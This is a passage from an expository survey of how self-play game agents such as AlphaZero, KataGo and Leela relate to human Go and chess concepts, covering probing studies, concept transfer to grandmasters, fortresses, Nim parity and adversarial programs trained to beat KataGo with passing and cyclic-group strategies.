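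Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the control words, and the scores for the two agents had a correlation of 0.97. An agent's activations can evidently carry information related to human Go vocabulary even if it hasn't learned from human games. Tomlin and colleagues also found that the terms were easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from a copy with random settings.

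The three terms the probes predicted best all belong to the opening, so a probe could do well on them by detecting a nearly empty board. One of the control words, "opponents", scored 0.85 for the imitation network and 0.89 for ELF OpenGo, higher than most Go terms, so the probes were partly detecting when reviewers tend to use certain words.

Low scores are just as hard to interpret. Reviewers seldom mention that a group is alive when both players can see it, so a comment may omit the word even when the idea applies to the position. The four patterns with exact rules scored much better, averaging 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo, against 0.68 and 0.70 for the terms. Part of that difference must come from noise in the comments.

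The patterns were clearest in early layers and the terms in later ones, as one would expect if the networks first detect local arrangements of stones and then build broader judgements from them. Ladders were the hardest of the four patterns to predict, though they were easier to predict in ELF OpenGo than in the imitation network, which often misplayed them. However, the rule labelled only moves that start or continue a ladder, so these results do not test the difficult part, which is working out who wins the ladder.

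The comparison also does not isolate the effect of self-play, because the networks differed in other ways. ELF OpenGo was much stronger and received recent positions as input, while the imitation network received liberty counts and a marker for ko. Exact labels would make future comparisons easier to interpret. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) recommends exact solutions as a standard for evaluating and interpreting programs like AlphaZero. With such solutions, a label could be based on a proof that a group is alive instead of the word "alive" in a comment.

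### Go terms and language models in 2026

Two studies from October 2026 use language models to study Go concepts. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, tested LoGos, a language model that recommends Go moves and explains them. They first trained it further on Tomlin and colleagues' comments, with added labels for terms such as atari. They then built 1,000 pairs of positions that differed in the location of one stone, so that the same move was an atari in only one of them.

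LoGos labelled the move correctly in both positions in only 14.6 per cent of pairs, compared with 25 per cent expected from coin tosses. In 58.1 per cent of pairs, it answered "atari" both times. Among real ataris from these pairs and 500 other positions, it recognised 69.8 per cent of threats to groups of two stones but 58.0 per cent of threats to groups of five or more. LoGos had learned from expert knowledge and human language but could not reliably apply one of the game's simplest terms. AlphaGo Zero successfully used many of its ideas without having words for them. Paired positions would also test self-play networks more strictly than comments, because both positions in a pair are from the same stage of the game.

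In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) used language models to propose ideas as short programs that return yes or no for a position. They kept an idea if its program returned yes more often in positions KataGo evaluated as winning than in losing ones. The accepted ideas included estimates of territory and a comparison of how many stones each side has in groups with one or two liberties.

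Press and Golubev then tested whether the ideas could separate good continuations from bad ones in new positions. The best model scored 0.314 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.159 when it proposed ideas directly for each position. This shows that some familiar Go ideas track KataGo's evaluations, but Press and Golubev do not claim that KataGo reasons with them. Each idea is an exact function of the position, so researchers could next probe for it in the activations of KataGo or Leela Zero.

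## Where self-play agents and people have different ideas

Because probes test for human ideas, they can't find an idea that only the network has. AlphaGo Zero's unfamiliar corner sequences suggest that such ideas exist, but a new sequence of moves is not yet an idea that a player could apply in other positions. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract more general ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to some of the world's best chess players. Other researchers have studied positions that people judge easily and self-play agents get wrong.

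### Finding a concept without a human label

Schut and colleagues, who released a first version in 2023, treat a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. Like a probe, a direction has one weight for each activation. Nobody can label positions for an unknown idea, so the researchers used comparisons from AlphaZero's own search instead:

1. They chose positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. This favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late.
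2. In each position, they recorded the line of play that the search preferred and several lines that it rejected. They ignored rejected lines that the search rated about as highly as the preferred one.
3. They ran the network on every position in these lines and recorded the activations.
4. They looked for the smallest set of weights that gives a higher weighted sum along the preferred line than along the rejected ones.

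The last step solves this problem:

$$\min \|\mathbf{v}\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^{+}_{t} \ge \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^{-}_{t,j} \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and } j$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the list of weights, $\mathbf{z}^{+}_{t}$ holds the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $\mathbf{z}^{-}_{t,j}$ holds those after $t$ moves of a rejected line that branches off at move $j$. As with the sparse probes, most weights end up at zero. All-zero weights would also satisfy the condition, so the computation has to exclude them. Suppose two activations have values of 0.9 and 0.2 in the preferred line and 0.4 and 0.6 in the rejected one. A weight of 1 on only the first activation satisfies the condition, because 0.9 is more than 0.4, but a weight of 1 on only the second does not, because 0.2 is less than 0.6.

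The condition has to hold at every step, so the direction represents a plan over several moves rather than a feature of a single position. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

They searched in the network's last block and in its policy head. To choose these layers, they ran 17,184 positions through the network and counted the independent directions in the activations. In the last block, positions from AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 directions and positions from grandmasters' games produced 7,857. The raw inputs from AlphaZero's games were slightly less varied than those from human games, so more varied positions do not explain AlphaZero's higher count.

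### Keeping what is useful and new

Many of the directions found this way represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether a weaker network could learn each concept. They collected more positions in which the same direction separated the preferred line from a rejected one, and called these the concept's prototypes. The weaker network was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final network in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes.

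The researchers trained the student to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the others. For comparison, they trained a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if training on its prototypes helped the student learn something useful. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

The next filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues found the main directions in which activations vary across human games, $\mathbf{u}^{h}_i$, and across AlphaZero's games, $\mathbf{u}^{a}_i$. They then measured how closely a combination of $k$ directions from each set could reproduce the concept:

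$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Bigl\|\mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf{u}^{h}_i\Bigr\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Bigl\|\mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf{u}^{a}_i\Bigr\|^2$$

The score is positive if the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduce the concept better than those from human games. A concept had to score above zero for every value of $k$ tested, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts left after the first filter. Fewer than 20 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

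A positive score means that a direction is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games, but people may already have had the idea.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The participants were four of the world's top grandmasters, including current and former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

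| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In a puzzle for one of the concepts, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. This leads to the grandmaster's position, except that Black's pawn is on h6. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, nine points of material for six. White stands better because the pawn move has weakened the shelter around Black's king. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose.

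In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

Chess players already know how to provoke a weakness or sacrifice a queen. Schut and colleagues argue that the combination is new, but acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They also compared the concept's direction with those of known concepts and found links to space and to recapturing pieces. A strong player may be able to learn the concept from examples, but nobody has defined it.

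The improvement is probably real, but its cause is uncertain. On average, the grandmasters solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept after studying the examples. Their scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for the average, but the variation between concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice its standard error.

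The study had no human control group. The student network's results could be compared with training on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random examples of AlphaZero's play. Schut and colleagues accept that the participants may simply have learned to look for a strange move, but consider this less likely for players who search for surprising moves all the time. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and each test had too few to average this out. Because each grandmaster studied different concepts, the results cannot show whether any one concept is generally teachable. Schut and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

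"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" suggests that people limit themselves by deciding in advance which ideas suit a position, while AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches play more readily between the two sides of the board.

### Fortresses

AlphaZero also makes mistakes that a club player could explain. Many of them involve fortresses, positions in which the side with far more material can't break through. The diagram shows a simple fortress from *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023). Capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's (K is a king, B a bishop and P a pawn). White moves next.

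```
     a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
 8   .  .  .  .  .  k  .  .
 7   .  .  .  .  .  B  p  .
 6   .  .  .  .  .  p  P  .
 5   .  K  .  .  p  P  .  .
 4   .  .  .  .  P  .  .  .
 3   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 2   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 1   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

White is a bishop ahead, but the game is a draw. The bishop can only move on light squares, so it can never attack Black's pawns, which are all on dark squares. The pawns block each other, so none of them can move. White's king can't win a pawn either, because the pawn on f6 protects e5, the pawn on g7 protects f6, and Black's king can stay close enough to protect g7 by moving back and forth between f8 and e7.

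Extra bishops don't help if they all move on light squares. Zahavy and colleagues include a position with nine such bishops, which is a draw although White is 27 points ahead. A person needs to see only once that nothing can attack the dark squares. A search that tries moves one at a time finds a large material advantage in every line, and the game isn't ruled a draw until each side has made 50 moves without a capture or pawn move.

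The physicist Roger Penrose composed a more elaborate position of this type to learn what is unique about the human brain. White has only a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. All three bishops move on dark squares, and White can draw by keeping the king on light squares.

Zahavy and colleagues gave this position to a version of AlphaZero that they had trained quickly. The policy head gave every legal move about the same probability, although only king moves to light squares save the game. The value head incorrectly forecast a win for White, and after a search the forecast changed to a loss, which was also incorrect.

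To find out why such positions are difficult, they let AlphaZero start half of its training games from puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. The Penrose set has 53 positions, mostly fortresses and other blocked positions, and AlphaZero has to predict the result of each. The Challenge set has 15 puzzles that require a series of correct moves. The success rate rose from 3.6 to 96.2 per cent on the Penrose set and from 11.8 to 76.5 per cent on the Challenge set. The size of the Penrose improvement is uncertain, because AlphaZero's starting score on that set was much higher in the paper's other tests. Even so, the result is good evidence that an agent can learn through self-play to judge these positions if it encounters them. The positions therefore do not support Penrose's argument that human creativity is not entirely algorithmic.

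But AlphaZero did not learn the general idea of a fortress. When Zahavy and colleagues split the Penrose set at random and trained AlphaZero on 36 positions, it judged 15 of the other 17 correctly, but many of those 17 were close variants of positions used in training. When they held back Penrose's original position and all its variants and trained AlphaZero on the rest, it judged only two of the 17 held-back positions correctly. A person who understands why one fortress holds can often recognise another with a different arrangement of pawns.

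### A team of different players

Zahavy and colleagues also tried to make AlphaZero's experience more varied. They trained one network to act as ten players by adding an input that tells it which player it is. Nine of the players received an extra reward for placing their pieces differently from the most similar player in the team. This extra reward faded as the players became different enough, so that they still tried to win. The main player was rewarded only for game results. In total, the team played as many training games as a single AlphaZero.

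For each puzzle, every player ran its own search, and a rule chose one answer using the players' forecasts and visits. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved with 100 million search passes per position. Hard Talkchess is a set of 200 puzzles that computer chess enthusiasts collected because they were hard for engines.

| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Team's main player | Team's chosen answer | At least one player |
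|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose | 45.3 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| Challenge | 30.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 53.3 |
| Hard Talkchess | 66.0 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 84.2 |

Some of the players judged Penrose's own positions correctly without training on them. The last column is an upper limit because it counts a puzzle as solved if any player solved it, even if the rule chose another player's wrong answer. The gap between the last two columns suggests that recognising the correct idea is a separate difficulty from having it. On the Penrose set, choosing among the players solved no more puzzles than the main player did alone.

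In ordinary games from 74 chosen openings, the main player was about 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero. Picking the best player for each opening, using results from other games with that opening, raised the advantage to 50 points.

These figures come from a single fully trained network of each type, so chance may account for some of the differences. In three smaller training runs, teams also solved more puzzles. Fortresses also remain difficult for programs built by hand. Crystal, an engine derived from Stockfish with special code for detecting fortresses, scored only 58.5 per cent on the Penrose set with 20 minutes per move. Zahavy and colleagues say that people can solve most puzzles of this kind, but they did not test people on these sets.

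### A simple plan that allows no mistakes

In an appendix to their paper on attacking KataGo, Wang and colleagues describe a Go position they constructed by hand. Black has many separate groups that together almost surround a large White group. Neighbouring Black groups have two empty points between them, and a Black stone on either point joins them.

Black can always win by following one rule. If White plays on one of the two points in a gap, Black plays on the other. If White plays anywhere else, Black joins any two groups still separate. Eventually Black's groups are all connected and surround the White group, and Black captures it. This is the same idea as the bridge in Hex, which Lovering and colleagues' self-play agent could use. Yet KataGo, playing Black against a copy of itself, loses from this position 40 per cent of the time.

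Wang and colleagues suggest that the plan is difficult for KataGo because it takes many moves and a single mistake loses the game. If White makes 25 threats and Black answers each one correctly 98 per cent of the time, Black survives them all with a probability of $0.98^{25} \approx 0.60$, and so loses about 40 per cent of the games. KataGo could therefore lose often even if it can usually connect its groups. The result suggests that KataGo evaluates each threat separately, whereas a person can adopt a rule and apply it to every gap. The board also looks nothing like a normal game, so KataGo's training may have included few similar positions.

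### Nim and the parity rule

Self-play training can fail in Nim, even though a complete winning rule fits in a few lines. The game starts with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter overall wins.

To apply the rule, a player writes each heap's size in binary, as a sum of ones, twos, fours and so on. Suppose the heaps hold 3, 4 and 5 counters:

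| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total in column | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The player should leave an even total in every column. Here only the twos column is odd, and taking two counters from the heap of 3 makes it even, leaving heaps of 1, 4 and 5. The opponent then has to change exactly one heap, which makes at least one column odd, and the player can always make every column even again. An empty board has even columns, so the player who follows the rule takes the last counter.

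Whether a total is odd or even is called its parity. For a list of digits $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each 0 or 1, the parity function is

$$P(x) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\right) \bmod 2$$

Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style agent on Nim in *Impartial Games*. It could learn to play on very small boards but could not handle ten or more heaps, although they expected a successful method to manage more than 50. On larger boards, the policy head was no better than random guessing at finding good moves, and the value head was no better than random guessing at predicting the winner. Changing the training settings made little difference.

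Parity problems are hard to learn because a partial count doesn't help predict the answer. If one digit in a column is hidden and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the total is equally likely to be odd or even, however many other digits are visible. A network that has learned to count all but one of the digits may still do no better than guessing, so training has very little to build on. In chess, by contrast, even a rough count of the pieces predicts the winner better than chance, and training can improve on it gradually.

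The self-play loop makes this worse because early games are nearly random, so the side with a winning position often loses and the value head learns from the wrong result. Zhou and Riis cite earlier experiments in which a modest share of wrong labels made a network's parity predictions no better than chance. If the value head's estimates are no better than chance, the search cannot find better moves for the policy head to imitate. The search can still solve small boards and endgames by trying every line of play.

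A revised version of the paper, which cites work from 2025, attributes the problem more to the networks' difficulty in learning parity than to the wrong labels. Networks can compute parity perfectly when researchers set the weights by hand, but learning those weights from examples is hard.

Nim is important because of the Sprague–Grundy theorem, which covers every finite game in which both players always have the same moves available and the last player to move wins. The theorem proves that each position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap. Zhou and Riis expect other games of this type to cause the same trouble. Chess and Go are not of this type, because each player plays only their own pieces or stones, but Zhou and Riis also found chess positions where Leela Chess Zero has difficulty because the winning move depends on parity.

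Nim's rule is easy to apply once explained, but few people would discover it just by playing. Players got it from the mathematician Charles Bouton, who published it in 1901. The agent had to learn from game results alone, so comparing it with people needs some care.

### Do stronger networks become less human?

Lomasov and colleagues claim more broadly that chess networks become less human-like as they optimise for performance. Their evidence comes from probes for six strategic ideas, such as control of the centre. In the early layers, the probes were up to 85 per cent accurate. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to 50 to 65 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance.

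Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a chess engine, a transformer with 270 million parameters, to predict Stockfish's evaluations of positions from human games. Because the engine did not learn by self-play, it is a useful contrast with AlphaZero, but it can't show what self-play does to human concepts.

The study also compares layers within a single trained network. Later layers are closer to the choice of move, but they have not had more training than earlier ones. Testing the claim would require following a network through training, as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero. They found that many human concepts became easier to detect in the network as it trained, and a few later became harder to detect.

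The probes may also have missed concepts in the later layers. This engine reads a position as a string of 79 symbols and keeps separate activations for each. The most accurate probes used only the activations from which the engine predicts its move, so they could not detect a concept stored only in the others. Another type of probe used all 79 sets and was also less accurate in later layers, but its accuracy was low even in the early ones.

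In Leela Chess Zero, which learns from self-play, Sandmann and colleagues found that each layer's ranking of the legal moves has almost nothing in common with the final ranking until the last few layers, so those layers evidently determine much of the choice of move. Yet one change in those layers, a shift towards safe moves, is easy to describe in human terms.

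## How adversaries were trained to beat KataGo

Fortresses and hand-made Go positions show that a self-play agent can misjudge a board set up for it, but not that an opponent can lead it into such a position during a normal game. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training programs solely to beat KataGo. They call such a program the adversary and its fixed opponent the victim. One of their adversaries won most of its games even when KataGo used ten million visits per move, and a human player then learned to win the same way.

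### Measuring an agent's worst case

A program's rating comes from games against opponents who are trying to play well in general. Exploitability measures how badly an agent does against the opponent best suited to beating it. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the exploitability of an agent $\pi$ is

$$E(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(u_B + u_W\right)$$

Here $u_B$ is the average result of the best possible opponent when it plays Black against $\pi$, and $u_W$ is its average result as White. A perfect player has an exploitability of 0, and an agent that always loses to this opponent has an exploitability of 1. Go is too large for anyone to find the best opponent, but the average result of any actual opponent gives a lower bound on exploitability. An adversary that wins 90 per cent of its games, playing each colour equally often, averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so its victim's exploitability is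 at least 0.8.

Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training falls well short of that ideal.

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against two Go agents that DeepMind had built with AlphaZero's method. The agents differed in how their value heads were trained. The stronger agent won about 77 per cent of their games against each other but was easier to exploit. Its adversary won roughly 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the weaker agent's adversary, so an agent's rating is a poor guide to how it performs against an opponent trained to beat it.

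The adversaries did much better when they trained first against a victim with one visit per move and then against victims with increasing search, up to 800 visits. Timbers and colleagues report a success rate of around 90 per cent with this method. From the published graph, Wang and colleagues read success rates of 90 per cent against a victim without search and 65 per cent against one with 800 visits. They estimate that the 800-visit victim's strength was between that of a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman. The agent was private, so outsiders could not check its strength by playing it.

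### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because it was the strongest Go program available to the public. Their main victim was a 40-block network, the strongest with a reliable rating at the time. They estimate that without search it plays like a weak professional, and that with more than about 128 visits per move it plays better than any human.

The adversary has no special powers during a game. It places stones or passes like any other player. In training, it can also run the victim's network on any position it likes, as anyone who downloads KataGo can, but it never sees the network's internal settings. Its training is KataGo's own self-play loop with four changes:

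1. The adversary plays against the victim instead of itself, and the victim's network stays frozen.
2. The adversary learns only from positions where it is its own turn. If it also learned from the victim's moves, it would partly learn to imitate KataGo.
3. In its tree search, the adversary uses the victim's policy head to predict the victim's replies.
4. The victims get stronger as the adversary improves.

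The third change is what makes traps attractive. Suppose a trap wins if the victim ignores it and loses if the victim answers correctly. A long ordinary search assumes a competent opponent, finds the correct answer and values the trap at −1. If the victim's policy head gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.1, the adversary's search instead values the trap at

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$$

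This calculation treats the victim as if it played without search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs the victim's whole search at each of the victim's turns. This version predicts the replies better but multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so they used it mainly for comparison.

The adversary's network had only six blocks and started with random weights. It would have learned little from results alone, because a random player loses nearly every game to KataGo. But like KataGo, it was also trained to predict who would own each point, so it could learn from games it lost. Raising the difficulty gradually also helped. The first adversary began against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training and moved on to a later one whenever it won more than half of its games.

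### The passing trick

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 20 days on a single graphics processor, or 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass one after the other, and the computer rules in these matches count almost every stone left on the board as alive. The diagram shows this on a tiny board, ignoring White's extra points for moving second. X is the adversary, playing Black, and O is KataGo.

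```
     a  b  c  d  e
 5   .  O  O  X  .
 4   .  O  O  X  .
 3   X  O  O  X  .
 2   .  O  O  X  .
 1   .  O  O  X  .
```

Black's stone on a3 is dead. Human players would agree to remove it, and White would win by 15 points to 10. Under the computer rules the stone stays. The four empty points in column a then touch both colours and count for neither side, so Black leads by 11 to 10. White could still capture the stone by playing a2 and a4. If White passes instead, Black passes too and wins.

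In the real games, the adversary took one corner and left stones scattered across the rest of the board. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 test games. On average, after its last move before the game ended, KataGo predicted that it would win by 135 points, but it lost by 86.

Even a crude version of this attack, which played random moves around the edge of the board, won 45 per cent of its games as White against KataGo without search. The trained adversary's win rate fell to about 15 per cent when KataGo searched with eight visits, and the adversary could not exploit KataGo at all when KataGo used 32 or more.

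The result caused a dispute about the rules. A person might also have passed in these positions, because by human custom KataGo had already won. Some people therefore suspected that KataGo had learned to follow human custom, or that its settings made it do so. Wang and colleagues reply that they switched off all of KataGo's options for human-style play. The network receives the scoring rules as an input, and it had trained under the rules used in these games. KataGo's developer estimated that these rules accounted for a few per cent of its training data, or 10 to 20 per cent counting variants with irrelevant differences.

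KataGo therefore made a real mistake under rules it had trained on. But the mistake is weak evidence about its grasp of life and death, since a human player could have judged the stones the same way and lost under the same rules.

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo by hand so that it could pass only when its remaining legal moves all lay in territory that would stay safe even if it passed for the rest of the game. The first adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against this version. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, as the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search.

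The patch created a new weakness. In a seki, two groups share their last liberties and whichever side moves there first loses its stones, so the right move is to pass. The patch often forces KataGo to play there anyway. Another adversary, trained from an early KataGo network instead of random settings, learned to set up these positions.

### The cyclic strategy

After KataGo was patched against the passing trick, Wang and colleagues repeated the whole attack. They trained the adversary in 28 stages, starting against a small, early KataGo network and working up to the strongest one, playing without search. Later stages gradually raised that network's search to 131,072 visits per move.

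The adversary's method changed during training. A Go expert on the team examined sample games from each stage and found no consistent plan in the early wins. These came from various errors KataGo made in judging liberties. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was luring KataGo into building one huge group with few liberties, surrounded by stones that KataGo could have captured. This worked only against KataGo without search. From about 270 million steps, most of the adversary's wins came from capturing a cyclic group, and towards the end of training this also worked against KataGo with search.

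In a typical game, the adversary plays poor moves from the start, and KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20 the adversary begins a small group in one quarter of the board, which soon looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a closed loop. From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo keeps playing elsewhere because it overestimates how safe the loop is. It can save the loop with an obvious move until move 189, when escape becomes impossible.

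The full training run used 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training, but less than 2 per cent as many games. Most of that computing went to the victim's search in the later stages. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6 per cent as much computing as KataGo, won 94 per cent of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

The strategy didn't depend on the patch. The table shows the adversary's results against the original KataGo, with the adversary using 600 visits per move.

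| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so chance could explain the difference between them, but not the drop from 97.3 to 72 per cent. Ten million visits per move is far more than anyone uses in practice. A single move at that setting takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, and ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth as many visits when it beat four leading professionals.

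The adversary did best when its own search used 128 to 600 visits. Looking further ahead did not help and may have made its results slightly worse. It won only on boards of at least 12 by 12 lines, the sizes on which it managed to set up the loop.

### How much more search helps

The researchers tested whether KataGo evaluates these positions better with more search. The team's Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits in these ten positions and noted whether it ranked a winning move first.

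| Visits | Positions with a winning move ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Search clearly helped, but these games came from an earlier adversary that had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The final adversary had learned to set traps that KataGo must search further ahead to discover in time. In 25 of the earlier adversary's wins, it captured the loop an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 of the final adversary's wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves.

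The researchers also gave KataGo one billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move every time. This shows that no practical amount of search is enough to avoid some of the traps. Search averages the network's forecasts, and that can't correct the error when nearly all of them are wrong in the same direction until the capture is very close. The test doesn't measure KataGo's average failure rate with that much search, because the researchers used positions in which it had already failed.

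The win rates probably understate KataGo's weakness. The adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and in five of those losses it had reached a winning position and then let the loop escape. It had chosen moves as if KataGo would reply without search. When the researchers let it simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions, two of which needed only ten simulated visits per reply.

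### An adversary that loses to beginners

The cyclic adversary is a very weak Go player. Tony Wang, a novice and one of the paper's authors, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, according to *Human games*, a page on the researchers' website. Wang beat the first adversary, which used the passing trick, by more than 250 points in both games. The researchers also let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

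The adversary was at some disadvantage in these games because its search used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have changed the results much, since the adversary also did badly against some older KataGo networks.

The ranking therefore runs in a circle. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and players far below professional level beat the adversary. Elo ratings can't describe this, because they place every player on a single line. On the Elo scale, a win rate of 97.3 per cent implies a lead of

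$$400 \log_{10}\frac{0.973}{0.027} \approx 623 \text{ points}$$

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 512 visits would be rated about 4,500, when the best human was rated 3,845. KataGo is even stronger with 4,096 visits. Because the adversary beats it at that setting, the rating formula would put the adversary above 5,100, even though a novice can beat the adversary.

The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats a novice, yet the novice beats the adversary. This circle is the best evidence that the adversary found a specific flaw, because if it had simply learned to play better Go than KataGo, it would have beaten the novice too. Earlier work had suggested that such circles become rarer in Go as players get stronger. That may still be true among strong players, but a strong player can lose to a weak one that has learned to exploit a particular flaw.

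### A person repeats the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 explanation of the research for a general audience, describes Pelrine as a 6-dan amateur, roughly the Go equivalent of an international master in chess. That is well below the level of the professionals who lose to these programs.

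Pelrine won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, an independent version of KataGo and the strongest program available there at the time. In the game Pelrine lost, the attack also captured the loop, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

Pelrine then gave the program a head start of three, five and finally nine stones, and won each time. A top professional with a nine-stone head start would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo when it used 100,000 visits per move.

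The plan is short enough to write down:

1. Build a small group inside the area that the program controls, and let the program surround it.
2. Loosely surround the stones that are doing the surrounding.
3. Fill the loop's liberties while the program plays elsewhere, and complete the capture before it notices.
4. Meanwhile, keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

A person could learn this only because the adversary's wins did not depend on exact sequences of moves or a peculiar arrangement of stones. Pelrine had to recognise the same kind of opportunity on boards the adversary had never reached. In this sense, training the adversary produced a strategic idea that people can understand and use, much as training AlphaZero did for the four grandmasters. The adversary's idea, however, works only against opponents with a particular weakness.

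### Other programs

The researchers ran the same adversary, without further training, against two other self-play programs at superhuman settings. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent). It still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so it often predicted their replies wrongly.

These rates are low, but a beginner should win no games. In a comment on the 2023 explanation, Tony Wang calculates that a player who won 3.5 per cent of games against the world's top-ranked human would be among the best 250 in the world. Wang adds that all the adversary's wins against the two programs came from the cyclic strategy.

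Pelrine's results suggest that the low win rates are due more to the adversary's narrow training than to any resistance in the other programs. Pelrine used the same idea to beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against it at 4,096 visits. Other people have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt.

KataGo's author, David Wu, reports in another comment that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all badly misjudged cyclic groups in test positions. In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that nearly every program people could test had the weakness. The programs learned from separate self-play runs but used similar networks and training methods, which suggests that the weakness comes from something in the shared method rather than an accident in KataGo's training.

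### Whether to call these programs superhuman

The 2023 explanation argues that a program isn't superhuman if strong human players can beat it consistently. One commenter objected that the credit belongs to the adversary, which needed a lot of computation to find the strategy. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that a player who wins by exploiting a flaw a computer found in an opponent's favourite opening still gets credit for the win.

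The same commenter suggested that Pelrine had exposed a flaw in one particular program, but withdrew this objection after Tony Wang described the results against Leela Zero and other programs.

Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) still call KataGo "superhuman" in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a 2024 news report in Scientific American, says the research shows that such superiority can be fragile.

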